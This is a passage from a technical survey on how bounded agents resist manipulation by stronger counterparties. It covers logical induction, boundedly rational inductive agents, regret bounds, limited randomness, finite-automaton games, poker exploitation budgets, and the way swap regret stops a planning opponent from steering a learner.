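The counterparty does not have to be good at mathematics. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski considers one that takes a sentence x that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, goes through the theorems of arithmetic in a predictable order, and proves "if x then t" for each theorem t. Most of these proofs only slightly lower the agent's odds on x, but together they push the odds towards zero. To prevent this, the agent would need to give a positive probability to x and all the theorems being true together, which Demski argues is impossible for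 a computable prior of this kind. The counterparty can therefore manipulate an agent that has far more computing power and predicts the next theorem well.

An agent can ignore a counterparty that presents a theorem the agent has already proved. But the agent must decide what to prove first, and a bad order could mislead it just as a counterparty could. Demski worries more about agents misleading themselves this way than about outsiders misleading them.

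A logical inductor avoids endless manipulation because its prices converge under any computable deductive process, including one that picks misleading theorems. It achieves this by giving up Bayesian updating on proofs, but Demski points out that an agent that updates in some other way may want to change its own rules.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way of keeping the Bayesian updates. His agent gives every sentence a fixed positive weight. It assumes that nature announces true sentences one at a time, drawing each at random according to these weights and skipping any that contradict earlier announcements. The agent's probability for a sentence is the probability that nature will announce it at some point. When someone proves a theorem, the agent updates both on the theorem being true and on it coming next in the sequence.

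Whatever the counterparty has shown so far, an undecided sentence could still be the next announcement, so its probability never falls below its weight. Its negation could also come next, so the probability never rises above one minus the negation's weight. If x has weight 0.02 and "not x" has weight 0.03, the agent's probability for x stays between 0.02 and 0.97 until x is proved or disproved. The probabilities also converge to values that depend only on which sentences the agent is eventually shown, not on their order.

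This protection is only partial. The weights of all sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and under these limits the probability of any other sentence can fall below 0.01. A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, another presentation of the same idea, found it unnatural to single out finitely many sentences from a family of essentially identical ones. Convergence rules out infinitely many large swings in probability, but a counterparty could still profit from several before the probabilities settle.

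### From beliefs to choices

Logical inductors set prices but do not choose actions. Choosing the action with the highest expected payoff at an inductor's prices requires the agent to judge what would have happened if it had acted differently. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this approach fails unless the agent randomises its choices. Their own theory, boundedly rational inductive agents, uses only the rewards the agent actually receives.

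In each round, the agent picks one option from a finite set and estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are the time-limited strategies mentioned earlier. Each one recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for taking it.

Oesterheld and colleagues require two things of the agent. One is no overestimation, meaning that in the long run its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards. An agent can easily satisfy this requirement alone by choosing badly and expecting little.

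The other requirement is coverage, which stops the agent from dismissing good advice. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises a higher reward than the agent's own estimate. To cover a hypothesis, the agent must either reject it only finitely many times or have evidence that its promises are too high. That evidence comes from a test set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record is the total reward minus the total promised in the test rounds so far, and it must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds of rejection.

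For example, a hypothesis that promises 0.9 but delivers 0.4 on each test has a record of −10 after twenty tests. The agent can reject it but must still test it occasionally so that the record keeps falling.

### Betting on digits of π

An example shows how the requirements work together. In round t, the agent chooses between an option that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π and one that pays a known amount x, which can change from round to round. By round 30, the digit is more than a billion places along. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, which nobody has proved.

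One hypothesis always recommends the sure payoff and promises exactly x. The payoff always equals the promised amount, so the hypothesis's record is 0 on any test set. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round onwards the agent's estimate is at least x.

Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Its tests yield an average reward of 0.50, so its record rises. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often too, and the same holds for hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.50 as well as at least x.

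Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it has to earn that much. It can do so only by betting on the digit when x is below 0.50 and taking the sure payoff when x is above 0.50, in all but a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent ends up averaging 0.55, compared with 0.45 from always taking the sure payoff and 0.50 from always betting on the digit.

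### An environment that predicts the agent

The Simplified Adversarial Offer is Oesterheld and colleagues' name for the earlier choice between a sure 0.5 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program rejects it. Standard decision theory contradicts itself here. A logically omniscient agent that chooses deterministically knows which option it will pick. If it will take the sure 0.5, it knows the other option would pay more, and if it will take the other option, it knows it will get nothing. Either way it should switch, which contradicts the assumption that it knew its choice.

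A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this difficulty. The hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually be at least 0.5. Only the sure option yields that much, so the agent learns to take it in almost every round.

The agent's regret is still high, because in each of those rounds the other option would have paid 1. An agent with private randomness could reduce its average regret to zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues reject minimising regret as a test of rationality. In one of their examples, the agent picks option A with probability p. Option A pays 0.25 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always picks A earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that always picks B has no regret but earns only 0.25.

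### What the agent is guaranteed

Oesterheld and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove a general guarantee. Suppose that in each round t, the agent can efficiently compute a number l_t and identify an option whose reward is at least l_t. Then, in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the l_t. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends that option and promises a reward of l_t. Its promises never fail, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

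In a game, this guarantees the agent the best payoff that a single fixed action can secure, which may be less than its security value. The column player in the earlier table of Left and Right could secure 0.5 by tossing a coin, but either column alone may yield 0, so the guarantee is 0. Two such agents playing each other can settle on almost any pattern of play in which both get more than this minimum. They can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, but cooperation is not guaranteed.

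Oesterheld and colleagues build the agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test.

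The allowance determines how quickly the agent learns. In the paper's example, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, which limits the agent's total overestimation over 10,000 rounds to at most about 16. But if earlier hypotheses keep bidding 0.5, the tenth on the list needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save enough from its allowance to match them. The paper's conditions also permit an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), which shortens the wait to about 660 rounds but raises the maximum overestimation over 10,000 rounds to about 327. Like logical induction, the criterion doesn't set a deadline for learning.

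The agent needs much less computation than the known logical inductor. If the hypotheses run in time g(t), the agent runs in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can grow arbitrarily slowly, provided it is easy enough to compute. The extra factor is necessary. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses it covers, one of them could simulate it, recommend an option it was not going to take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject that hypothesis repeatedly without ever testing it. So this theory, like logical induction, protects an agent only relative to strategies that compute less than it does. A stronger counterparty still cannot take away a payoff that the agent can guarantee itself, but it may know of better options that the agent never finds.

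The agent also ignores how its choice affects later rounds. Suppose a counterparty offers it 0.5 or 0.6. If it takes 0.5, it gets the same offer in the next round, but if it takes 0.6, the next round pays only 0.1 before the offer returns. Always taking 0.5 would average 0.5. The guarantee compares the agent with the best sure payoff in each round it faces, so the agent has to learn to take 0.6 whenever it can, which averages 0.35.

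## Regret bounds that hold against any opponent

Logical inductors and boundedly rational inductive agents learn eventually, but neither theory gives a bound on how long this takes. Regret bounds limit how far an agent can fall behind certain simple alternatives in any given number of rounds.

In the standard setting, which Hartline reviews, an agent picks one of k actions in each of n rounds and then sees what every action would have paid. External regret is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned than the agent did, on the same sequence of opponent moves. If u_i(a) is the payoff of action a in round i, and a_i is the action the agent took, the regret per round is

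(1/n) × [ max_a Σ_i u_i(a) − Σ_i u_i(a_i) ]

Suppose an agent earns 40 over 100 rounds, and would have earned 55 by playing its first action every round or 35 by playing its second. Its regret is 0.15 per round. The comparison keeps the opponent's moves fixed, even if the opponent would have reacted to different play.

### Exponential weights

The best-known rule for keeping regret low is exponential weights, which goes back to work by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and Freund and Schapire in 1997. Every action starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the agent multiplies each action's weight by (1 + ε)^(u/h), where u is the action's payoff in that round, whether or not the agent chose it, h is the highest possible payoff and ε is a learning rate. The agent then picks its next action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

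With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles in each round where its payoff is 1. The table shows four rounds for an agent with two actions, A and B.

| Round | Weights of A and B | Action that pays 1 | Probability that the agent picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | A | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | A | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | B | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | B | 1/3 |

The agent's expected total is the sum of the last column, 1.7. Playing either action in every round would have earned 2, so the expected regret is 0.3 in total, or 0.075 per round.

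The proof that regret stays low tracks the sum of all the weights, W. Take h = 1 for simplicity. W starts at k. For any payoff u between 0 and 1, (1 + ε)^u is at most 1 + εu, so each round multiplies W by at most 1 + ε times the agent's expected payoff in that round. Since 1 + x is never more than e^x, W ends at no more than k × e^(εA), where A is the agent's expected total. But W is also at least as large as the weight of the best action, which is (1 + ε)^B if that action's total is B. Taking logarithms gives

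B × ln(1 + ε) ≤ ln k + εA

and because ln(1 + ε) is at least ε − ε², it follows that

A ≥ (1 − ε)B − (ln k)/ε

B is at most n, so the agent falls behind by at most εn + (ln k)/ε. Raising the learning rate ε increases the first term and reduces the second. The two terms are equal when ε = √((ln k)/n), and the regret per round is then at most 2 × √((ln k)/n). For payoffs between 0 and h, the bound is 2h × √((ln k)/n).

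With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.03 per round, or 303 in total. It falls to 0.01 per round at about 92,000 rounds. The same bound with two actions gives the earlier limit of 167 on what a factoring counterparty can take from the ticket agent.

The proof does not depend on where the payoffs come from, so the regret bound holds even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, knows the agent's algorithm and remembers every past move. The only requirement is that the opponent choose its move without knowing the agent's random draw for that round.

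Adding actions raises the bound only slightly but greatly increases the computation required. With 2^100 actions, the bound for 10,000 rounds is only about 0.17, but the agent would have to update 2^100 weights after every round. A bounded agent can therefore use exponential weights to choose among ten ways of quoting a price, but not among all possible strategies for chess. Exponential weights also requires the agent to see the payoffs it would have received from its other actions, although Deng and colleagues note that some low-regret rules need only the payoff of the action taken.

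### What the learner earns in a game

In a repeated game, low average regret guarantees an agent nearly its security value, v. By definition, some mixture of the agent's actions averages at least v against every move the opponent can make, so it would have averaged at least v against the moves the opponent actually made. The mixture's average is a weighted average of its individual actions' averages, so at least one of those actions would also have averaged at least v. The agent's average payoff is below that of the best single action by at most its average regret, so it is at least v minus that regret.

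The agent doesn't need to know v, the safe mixture or even the opponent's payoffs. In the earlier table of Left and Right, the column player's security value is 0.5, and by using exponential weights it would average at least 0.48 per round over 10,000 rounds. A boundedly rational inductive agent was guaranteed only 0 in that game.

In a zero-sum game, this also limits what the opponent can win, because the opponent gains what the agent loses. The opponent's average payoff is therefore at most −v plus the agent's regret. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, −v is the opponent's own security value. Deng and colleagues prove this limit for all games in which the two players' payoffs add up to a constant.

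The second half of the argument fails when the players' interests partly align. The agent still gets its security value minus its regret, but the opponent's gains no longer have to reduce the agent's payoff. In the Left and Right table, if the column player averages 0.5, the row player's average could be anything from 1.5 to 3.5. Low external regret therefore does not by itself limit what the opponent earns, and an opponent that plans ahead can exploit this unless the agent also has low swap regret, a stricter standard.

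### Why the randomness must stay secret

An agent that chooses deterministically cannot have low regret against every opponent. An opponent that knows the agent's rule can compute its next action, then assign a reward of 0 to that action and 1 to every other, so the agent's total reward is 0. With two actions, the agent chooses one of them in at most half of the n rounds, and always choosing that one would have given a total reward of at least n/2. The agent's regret is therefore at least 0.5 per round. With ten actions, the same argument gives at least 0.9.

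An agent could always pick the action with the highest total payoff so far. This works well if payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution in every round, but an opponent can reward two actions in alternate rounds so that the agent always picks the one that earns nothing that round.

Another low-regret rule in Hartline's review fixes this by giving each action a random head start and then following the leader. For each action, the agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ε until it gets heads, and the head start is h times the number of tails. The regret bound is 2h × √((1 + ln k)/n), or about 0.036 in the example with 10 actions. But if the agent draws the head starts only once, its play is deterministic from then on. An opponent that reacts to the agent's moves could gradually infer the head starts and predict its next move, so the agent should draw new ones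 every round.

Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. A generator is secure if no polynomial-time program can tell its output from truly random bits, except by a negligible margin. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no such program can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance.

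A counterparty with more computing power might try every seed. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a few hundred observed bits would usually be enough to rule out all but one. Once the counterparty knows the seed, it can predict the agent's random choices, and the agent's regret can be one half or more. An agent that uses a pseudorandom generator is therefore protected only from opponents that cannot break the generator, even though the regret bound itself places no limit on the opponent's computing power.

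### How many random bits an agent needs

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only safe strategy is to toss a fair coin every round, which takes n random bits for n rounds.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011) show in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player has fewer than (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ per round on average. Against such an opponent, a player with 900 random bits for 1,000 rounds can expect to lose at least 100 in total.

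The opponent wins by listing every sequence of moves the player could be following, one for each setting of the player's random bits. Each round, it predicts the move that most of the remaining sequences make, then crosses out the sequences that don't match the player's actual move. If a share p of the sequences agree with the prediction, the opponent's expected gain is 2p − 1, and it learns an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits about the player's randomness. The gain and the information always add up to at least 1, so over 1,000 rounds they total at least 1,000. Since there are only 900 bits to learn, the opponent must win at least 100 on average.

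The limit is tight, because if both players toss coins for the first (1 − γ)n rounds and then follow a fixed pattern, neither can gain more than γ per round by changing strategy. Budinich and Fortnow prove that such an approximate equilibrium exists if and only if both players have (1 − γ)n random bits.

*Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) gives the corresponding limit for every zero-sum game. Entropy measures randomness in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a biased toss has less. Let U(γ) be the highest payoff a player can guarantee in a single round with at most γ bits of entropy. As the game gets longer, the average payoff the player can guarantee with γ bits per round approaches (cav U)(γ), where cav U is the smallest concave function that is never below U.

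The concave function appears because a player can save its randomness for some of the rounds. With half a bit of randomness per round in matching pennies, a player could show heads with probability 0.89 in every round, but an opponent that always bet on heads would win 0.78 per round on average. If the player instead tosses a fair coin every second round and plays predictably in between, it loses 0.5 per round on average, which is the best it can do.

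These results assume an opponent with unlimited computing power. Crossing out sequences in Budinich and Fortnow's proof involves counting problems that are believed to be much harder than NP-complete ones. If both players must run in polynomial time, n^δ random bits are enough for n rounds, for any δ above 0, provided one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes appears to be. The remaining advantage to either player is smaller than 1/n^c for any fixed c. With δ = 1/2, a million rounds would take about 1,000 random bits, although the theorem covers only sufficiently large n.

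Budinich and Fortnow also prove the converse, that such equilibria are impossible if one-way functions do not exist. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

Under a further assumption about hard problems, a player needs only a number of random bits proportional to log n. But this works only against opponents that run within a fixed time limit, such as n³, and the player itself may need more time than that, so the result is little help to an agent facing a computationally stronger party.

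*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the analysis beyond matching pennies. If every equilibrium of a zero-sum game requires a player to use at least β bits of entropy in one round, every equilibrium of the n-round version requires at least βn bits. Rock-paper-scissors needs log₂ 3 bits per round, or about 1,585 bits for 1,000 rounds. A player with only (1 − ε)βn bits loses at least a constant amount per round to an unlimited opponent, where the constant depends on the game and on ε.

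Hubáček and colleagues also show that if one-way functions did not exist, a polynomial-time opponent could predict the player's next move. It would play its own safe strategy while a learning algorithm reconstructed the player's random bits from the player's earlier moves. This works in any zero-sum game without a weakly dominant action, against any player whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than n. But the proof guarantees the opponent a profit in only one round, so its average gain may be as small as a constant divided by n. They leave open whether an efficient opponent could win a constant amount per round.

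Some games that are not zero-sum need very little randomness. In one example, both players earn 3 per round by cooperating, and a player who defects earns 6 once. They cooperate until the last round and then play matching pennies. If either defects early, the other switches to a punishment that leaves the defector with at most −3 per round for the rest of the game. Neither player therefore gains by defecting, and each needs only one random bit however long the game lasts. This requires that, for each player, some equilibrium of the single-round game gives that player more than the lowest payoff its opponents could hold it to. Otherwise, the threat of punishment would not deter that player.

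### When randomness has a price

Halpern and Pass consider a version of rock-paper-scissors that deducts 1 from a player's payoff for a deterministic strategy and 2 for one that randomises. This game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where each is a best response to the other. Against any given opponent, some single move does at least as well as a random mixture before the deduction, and its deduction is 1 smaller, so neither player would randomise. But if both play deterministically, at least one can do better by switching moves.

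The problem remains even if the first 10,000 steps of computation don't reduce a player's payoff and only later steps do. A program that tosses at most T fair coins has 2^T equally likely outcomes, which it cannot divide into three equal groups. It can get extremely close to one third each, so approximate equilibria exist but an exact one does not. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium always exists if no computation, including randomising, reduces payoffs, provided that the game is computable and has finitely many types of player and possible moves.

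A bounded agent that saves on randomness may therefore be responding sensibly to its current opponent while becoming predictable to the next one.

### Players with limited memory

An agent can also store random choices in advance and reuse them. Game theorists study this by modelling players as finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states, and each state determines its move. Its next state depends on its current state and the opponent's latest move. Each player secretly picks an automaton, possibly at random, and the two automata play each other forever. The number of states limits how much a player can remember during the game, but not how much it can compute when choosing an automaton.

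Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much larger one automaton must be to beat another in a zero-sum game, and found that a polynomial advantage in size, such as s^10 states against s, gives no benefit in the limit. Ben-Porath's 1991 working paper gives the exact condition. If the smaller player has s states, the larger has m, and (ln m)/s tends to 0 as s grows, then the average payoff tends to the value of the single-round game, just as if the players were equally matched.

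The smaller player can defend itself by drawing s moves at random from its safe strategy, storing one in each state and repeating the sequence forever. There are exponentially many such sequences, and the larger player does not have enough states to adapt to all of them.

A player with about e^(c × s × ln s) states, for some constant c, can identify which s-state automaton it is facing and then respond perfectly. The smaller player then gets only what a single fixed action can guarantee, which is −1 in matching pennies. Ben-Porath's construction needs about 10^25 states to do this to a ten-state player.

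Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the exact threshold for the number of states, m, that the larger player needs to predict a smaller player with s states almost perfectly in every zero-sum game with given sets of moves. In the limit, (log m)/s must be at least the logarithm of the number of moves available to whichever player has fewer. For matching pennies, the threshold is around 2^s states, or about 10^30 when the smaller player has 100. Neyman had already proved in 1997 that 2.001^s states are enough. With 1.999^s, the larger player still wins almost every round, but its average payoff stays slightly below 1.

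Their larger automaton contains a huge list of random move sequences, each slightly longer than s, and tries them one after another. When a stretch of one sequence wins nearly every round, the automaton keeps repeating it. This repetition can trap the smaller automaton, which has only s states and so must return to an earlier one within s + 1 rounds, in a losing cycle.

Stored randomness runs out against an opponent with unlimited memory. According to Neyman and Spencer, *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) shows that such an opponent can predict an s-state player in almost every round if the game lasts much longer than s log s rounds. For 1,000 states, s log₂ s is about 10,000. Neyman conjectured that the unlimited opponent gains nothing in games much shorter than s log s rounds.

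### Loss budgets in poker

The safe strategy in a zero-sum game guarantees the security value but often wins little from weak opponents. An agent can win more by exploiting an opponent's mistakes, but it then becomes exploitable itself. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) built a poker system that departs from its safe strategy only within a fixed limit on losses.

The system was tested mainly on Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with 288 distinct decision situations. It counts the opponent's actions and waits for clear evidence that the opponent is departing from equilibrium play. It then builds a cautious model of the opponent and solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with weight p and plays freely otherwise. With a higher p, the system exploits the model more aggressively.

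Before using the new strategy, the system searches the full game tree for the opponent's best reply. The certificate is the most that any opponent could win per hand, on average, beyond the value of the game. If it exceeds the budget of 0.15 chips, the system tries a lower p or returns to the safe strategy. Because the certificate does not depend on the model, a mistaken model can reduce the system's winnings but can't make the strategy it plays exceed the budget, apart from a small numerical error in the value of the game. This holds even if the opponent knows the strategy, as long as it can't predict the system's random choices.

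Li and Huang ran 800 hands against each of 24 scripted opponents, ten times each. The gains in the table are the expected chips per hand above the value of the game, averaged over the final fifth of the hands.

| Method | Average gain | Highest possible loss per hand |
|---|---|---|
| System with a budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands, safe strategy in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
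| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Mixing in the best response to the model earned slightly more but carried nearly fourteen times the budgeted risk. Because of its caution, the budgeted system captured less than a fifth of the gain available with full knowledge and made a profit against only 13 of the 24 opponents. Small departures from equilibrium spread over many decisions can take thousands of hands to confirm.

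Checking a strategy took about 3 milliseconds, while constructing it took 6.6 seconds. But the exact check requires searching the whole game, and Li and Huang used only games small enough to solve.

They also tested the system against opponents that adapted to it. One played weakly at first, then switched to the best response once the system had begun to exploit it. The system lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget. Another opponent recomputed its best response whenever the system changed strategy. The system's worst hand had an expected loss of 0.0633 chips, equal to the limit in its certificate, while the version without a budget lost an average of 1.79 per hand.

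## How a planning opponent steers a learning agent

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent can steer a learning agent even if the agent has low external regret. Deng and colleagues built a small game in which this works against exponential weights and many similar rules. In the version below, the planning opponent (the leader) picks a row and the learning agent (the learner) picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

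| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader gets its highest payoff, 2, when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. But the learner gets 0 by answering Down with Right and would get 1 by answering with Mid. To keep the learner from playing Mid, a leader that commits to a fixed strategy has to play Up at least half the time, and it loses 2 whenever it plays Up and the learner plays Right.

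| How often the leader plays Up | Learner's best response | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/2 | Mid | −2 |
| Between 1/2 and 10/11 | Right | 0 or less |
| More than 10/11 | Left | 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

### The steering plan

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the leader plays Up for the first 500 and Down for the rest. Hartline works through this plan with a simplified learner, which always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The last column of the table shows what the learner would have earned by playing only Left, only Mid or only Right from the start.

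| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader's gain | Learner's gain | Totals for Left, Mid, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The leader averages 0.9 per round. If the learner's payoff for Left against Up were less than 0.1, the learner would stop playing Left sooner and the leader's average would be closer to 1. A learner that uses exponential weights changes its probabilities gradually, so the leader's average is lower in a short game but approaches the same figure as the game gets longer.

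The learner ends with a total of 0. No single action would have earned more, so its external regret is also 0.

The leader gains its extra 900 without making the learner worse off. The learner could not have guaranteed itself more than 0, and it would also have averaged 0 if the leader had committed to tossing a fair coin between Up and Down. The learner did miss a chance to earn 1 in each of the last 450 rounds by playing Mid. But if it had started playing Mid, the leader would have lost 2 per round and had good reason to stop playing Down, so the learner could not have counted on the full 450.

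### Mean-based learners

The plan works because the learner's totals are out of date. Mid is the best response in every round from 501 onwards, but its total still includes the 500 the learner would have lost by playing it against Up. That total takes the whole second half of the game to recover.

Deng and colleagues show that the same plan works against every mean-based learner. A learning rule is mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total payoff is far behind another's. In a game of T rounds, it plays any action that trails another by more than γT with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to 0 as T grows. If γ is 0.01 and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the learner has at most a 1 percent chance of playing an action that trails by more than 100. Exponential weights and the rule that gives each action a random head start are both mean-based, as are some rules for learners that see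 only the payoff of the action they took.

The leader does not need to know which of these rules the learner uses. The totals depend only on the leader's own moves and the learner's payoffs, so a leader that knows the payoffs can calculate the totals and write its whole plan before the game starts. Secret random draws do not protect the learner, because the leader only has to predict the learner's probabilities. Finding the most profitable plan can be much harder than finding one that beats the Stackelberg value.

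If the leader kept playing Down after round 1,000, Mid would overtake the other actions and the leader would start losing 2 per round. A leader that misjudges the length of the game could therefore lose some of its gains.

### The no-regret buyer

Steering harms the learner in some auctions. Mark Braverman and colleagues began this line of research in 2018 by studying a seller who faces the same buyer in every round. The buyer's value for the item changes from round to round, and only the buyer knows it. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) explains that the seller can take the full surplus from a buyer that chooses its bids with a standard learning rule, leaving the buyer with no net gain.

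Suppose the item is worth 2 to the buyer in 40 percent of rounds and 1 in the rest. The best fixed price is 1, which always sells and earns the seller 1 per round, while a price of 2 sells in only 40 percent of rounds and earns 0.8 on average. At a price of 1, the buyer's surplus averages 0.4. A seller that changes its auction over time can push its average revenue from a mean-based buyer towards 1.4, the item's average value, and the buyer's surplus then falls towards 0.

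Low external regret does not prevent this. The buyer can always decline to buy, so its security value is 0, and it still gets about that much. It loses only relative to the 0.4 it would have kept at the best fixed price. Deng and colleagues note that Braverman's group also found low-regret rules that limit the seller to the revenue of the best single auction, so a buyer can protect itself by using one of those rules.

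### Swap regret

Swap regret is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it played it, with the best substitute for it. In the notation used earlier for external regret, the swap regret per round is

(1/n) × max_f Σ_i [ u_i(f(a_i)) − u_i(a_i) ]

where f assigns a substitute to every action and can leave some unchanged. External regret allows only substitutions that replace every action with the same one, so it is never higher than swap regret.

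In the steering game, the learner's best substitution is to keep Left and replace Right with Mid. This would have earned it 450 more, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round even though its external regret is 0.

The difference cannot be large when the learner has only two actions, A and B. The only possible substitutions are to play A throughout, play B throughout, or exchange the two. Playing A throughout changes only the rounds in which the learner played B, and playing B throughout changes only the rounds in which it played A. Exchanging them makes both changes, so its gain is the sum of the other two gains and is small if both of them are. Deng and colleagues conclude that any low-regret learner with two actions holds the leader to its Stackelberg value in the long run, which is why the steering game needs its third column.

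Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any rule with low external regret into one with low swap regret. In Hartline's presentation, a learner with k actions runs k copies of the original rule, one for each action. In each round:

1. Every copy recommends a probability for each action.
2. The learner finds probabilities p that reproduce themselves. If it picks a copy according to p and then follows that copy's recommendation, its overall chance of playing each action must again be p.
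3. It draws its action from p.
4. It reports every action's payoff to every copy, multiplied by the probability p gives to that copy's action.

For example, suppose copy A recommends action A with probability 0.9 and copy B recommends it with probability 0.3. The learner should play A with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. For k actions, finding these probabilities means solving k linear equations, which a computer can do quickly.

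For copy A, the fourth step weights each round by the probability that the learner plays A. Because copy A has low external regret, its recommendations earn nearly as much over these weighted rounds as any single substitute for A would, and the same is true of the other copies. Because p reproduces itself, the copies' payoffs add up to the learner's payoff. The learner therefore earns nearly as much as it would have under any set of substitutes, and its swap regret is at most k times the regret of one copy.

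A refined version with exponential weights has a swap regret of at most 2h × √((k ln k)/n) per round, where h is the highest possible payoff. With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.1, compared with 0.03 for external regret. The learner needs ten times as many rounds to lower the swap regret bound to 0.03. Using calibrated forecasts is another way to achieve low swap regret.

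### Why low swap regret stops steering

A learner with low swap regret would soon stop playing Right in the steering game. It judges Right only by the rounds in which it played Right, and in those rounds the leader played Down. Mid's earlier losses against Up do not count, so Mid looks better almost immediately.

Deng and colleagues prove the general case by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played some action b, the leader played some mixture of moves, α. If the learner has no swap regret, no other action would have earned it more in those rounds, so b is a best response to α. This means b could have been the learner's reply if the leader had publicly committed to α. By definition, no such commitment earns the leader more than its Stackelberg value, V. The leader therefore averages at most V in each group of rounds, and so at most V overall.

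In practice swap regret is small but not zero. Hartline therefore bounds how much a leader could earn from a mixture against which b falls short of the best response by at most r. The bound is V + C × r, where C is a constant that depends on the game. Averaging this bound over all the groups shows that the leader earns at most V plus C times the learner's swap regret per round.

The steering game has C = 2. With a swap regret of 0.45, the bound is 0.9, which is exactly what the leader earned.

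C can be very large, in which case the protection takes effect slowly. Hartline illustrates this with another game, shown here with a specific value for the learner's smallest payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.001 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the leader ever plays Up, the learner's best response is Right, so the leader's Stackelberg value is 0. But a learner that keeps playing Left against Up loses only 0.001 per round, while the leader gains 1. Here C is 1,000. If the learner uses the refined version above and allows for payoffs of up to 1, its bound on swap regret stays above 0.001 for about 5.5 million rounds. A learner that knew its payoffs could never exceed 0.001 could adjust its learning rate and respond sooner.

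### Why low swap regret is necessary

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that no standard easier than low swap regret can protect a learner in every game. If a learning rule has a total swap regret of R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a leader earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the same number of rounds.

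The proof builds the game from the bad sequence. The leader has one action for each round of the sequence, and playing action t gives the learner the payoffs of round t. By playing its actions in order, the leader makes the learner repeat its mistakes. In each round, the leader's payoff is half of what the learner would have gained by switching to the best substitute, so the leader's total is R/2. If the leader commits to a fixed strategy instead, the learner's best response leaves no gain from switching, so the leader's Stackelberg value is at most 0.

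Mansour and colleagues also show that the leader needs at most 2^N different actions if the learner has N, however many rounds they play. If the learner has three actions, eight are enough for the leader.

A learner is therefore non-manipulable in every game if and only if it has low swap regret. Non-manipulable means that, in the long run, an opponent can't earn more per round by changing its strategy over time than by playing its best fixed strategy. A learner with high swap regret may still be non-manipulable in a particular game, as exponential weights is in any zero-sum game.

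The learner can also benefit directly from low swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that for any rule with high swap regret, there is some opponent against which the learner would earn strictly more with a low-swap-regret rule, assuming the opponent plays its most profitable plan against each rule. No other rule does at least as well as a low-swap-regret rule against every opponent while doing better against some.

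### Private information and sequences of moves

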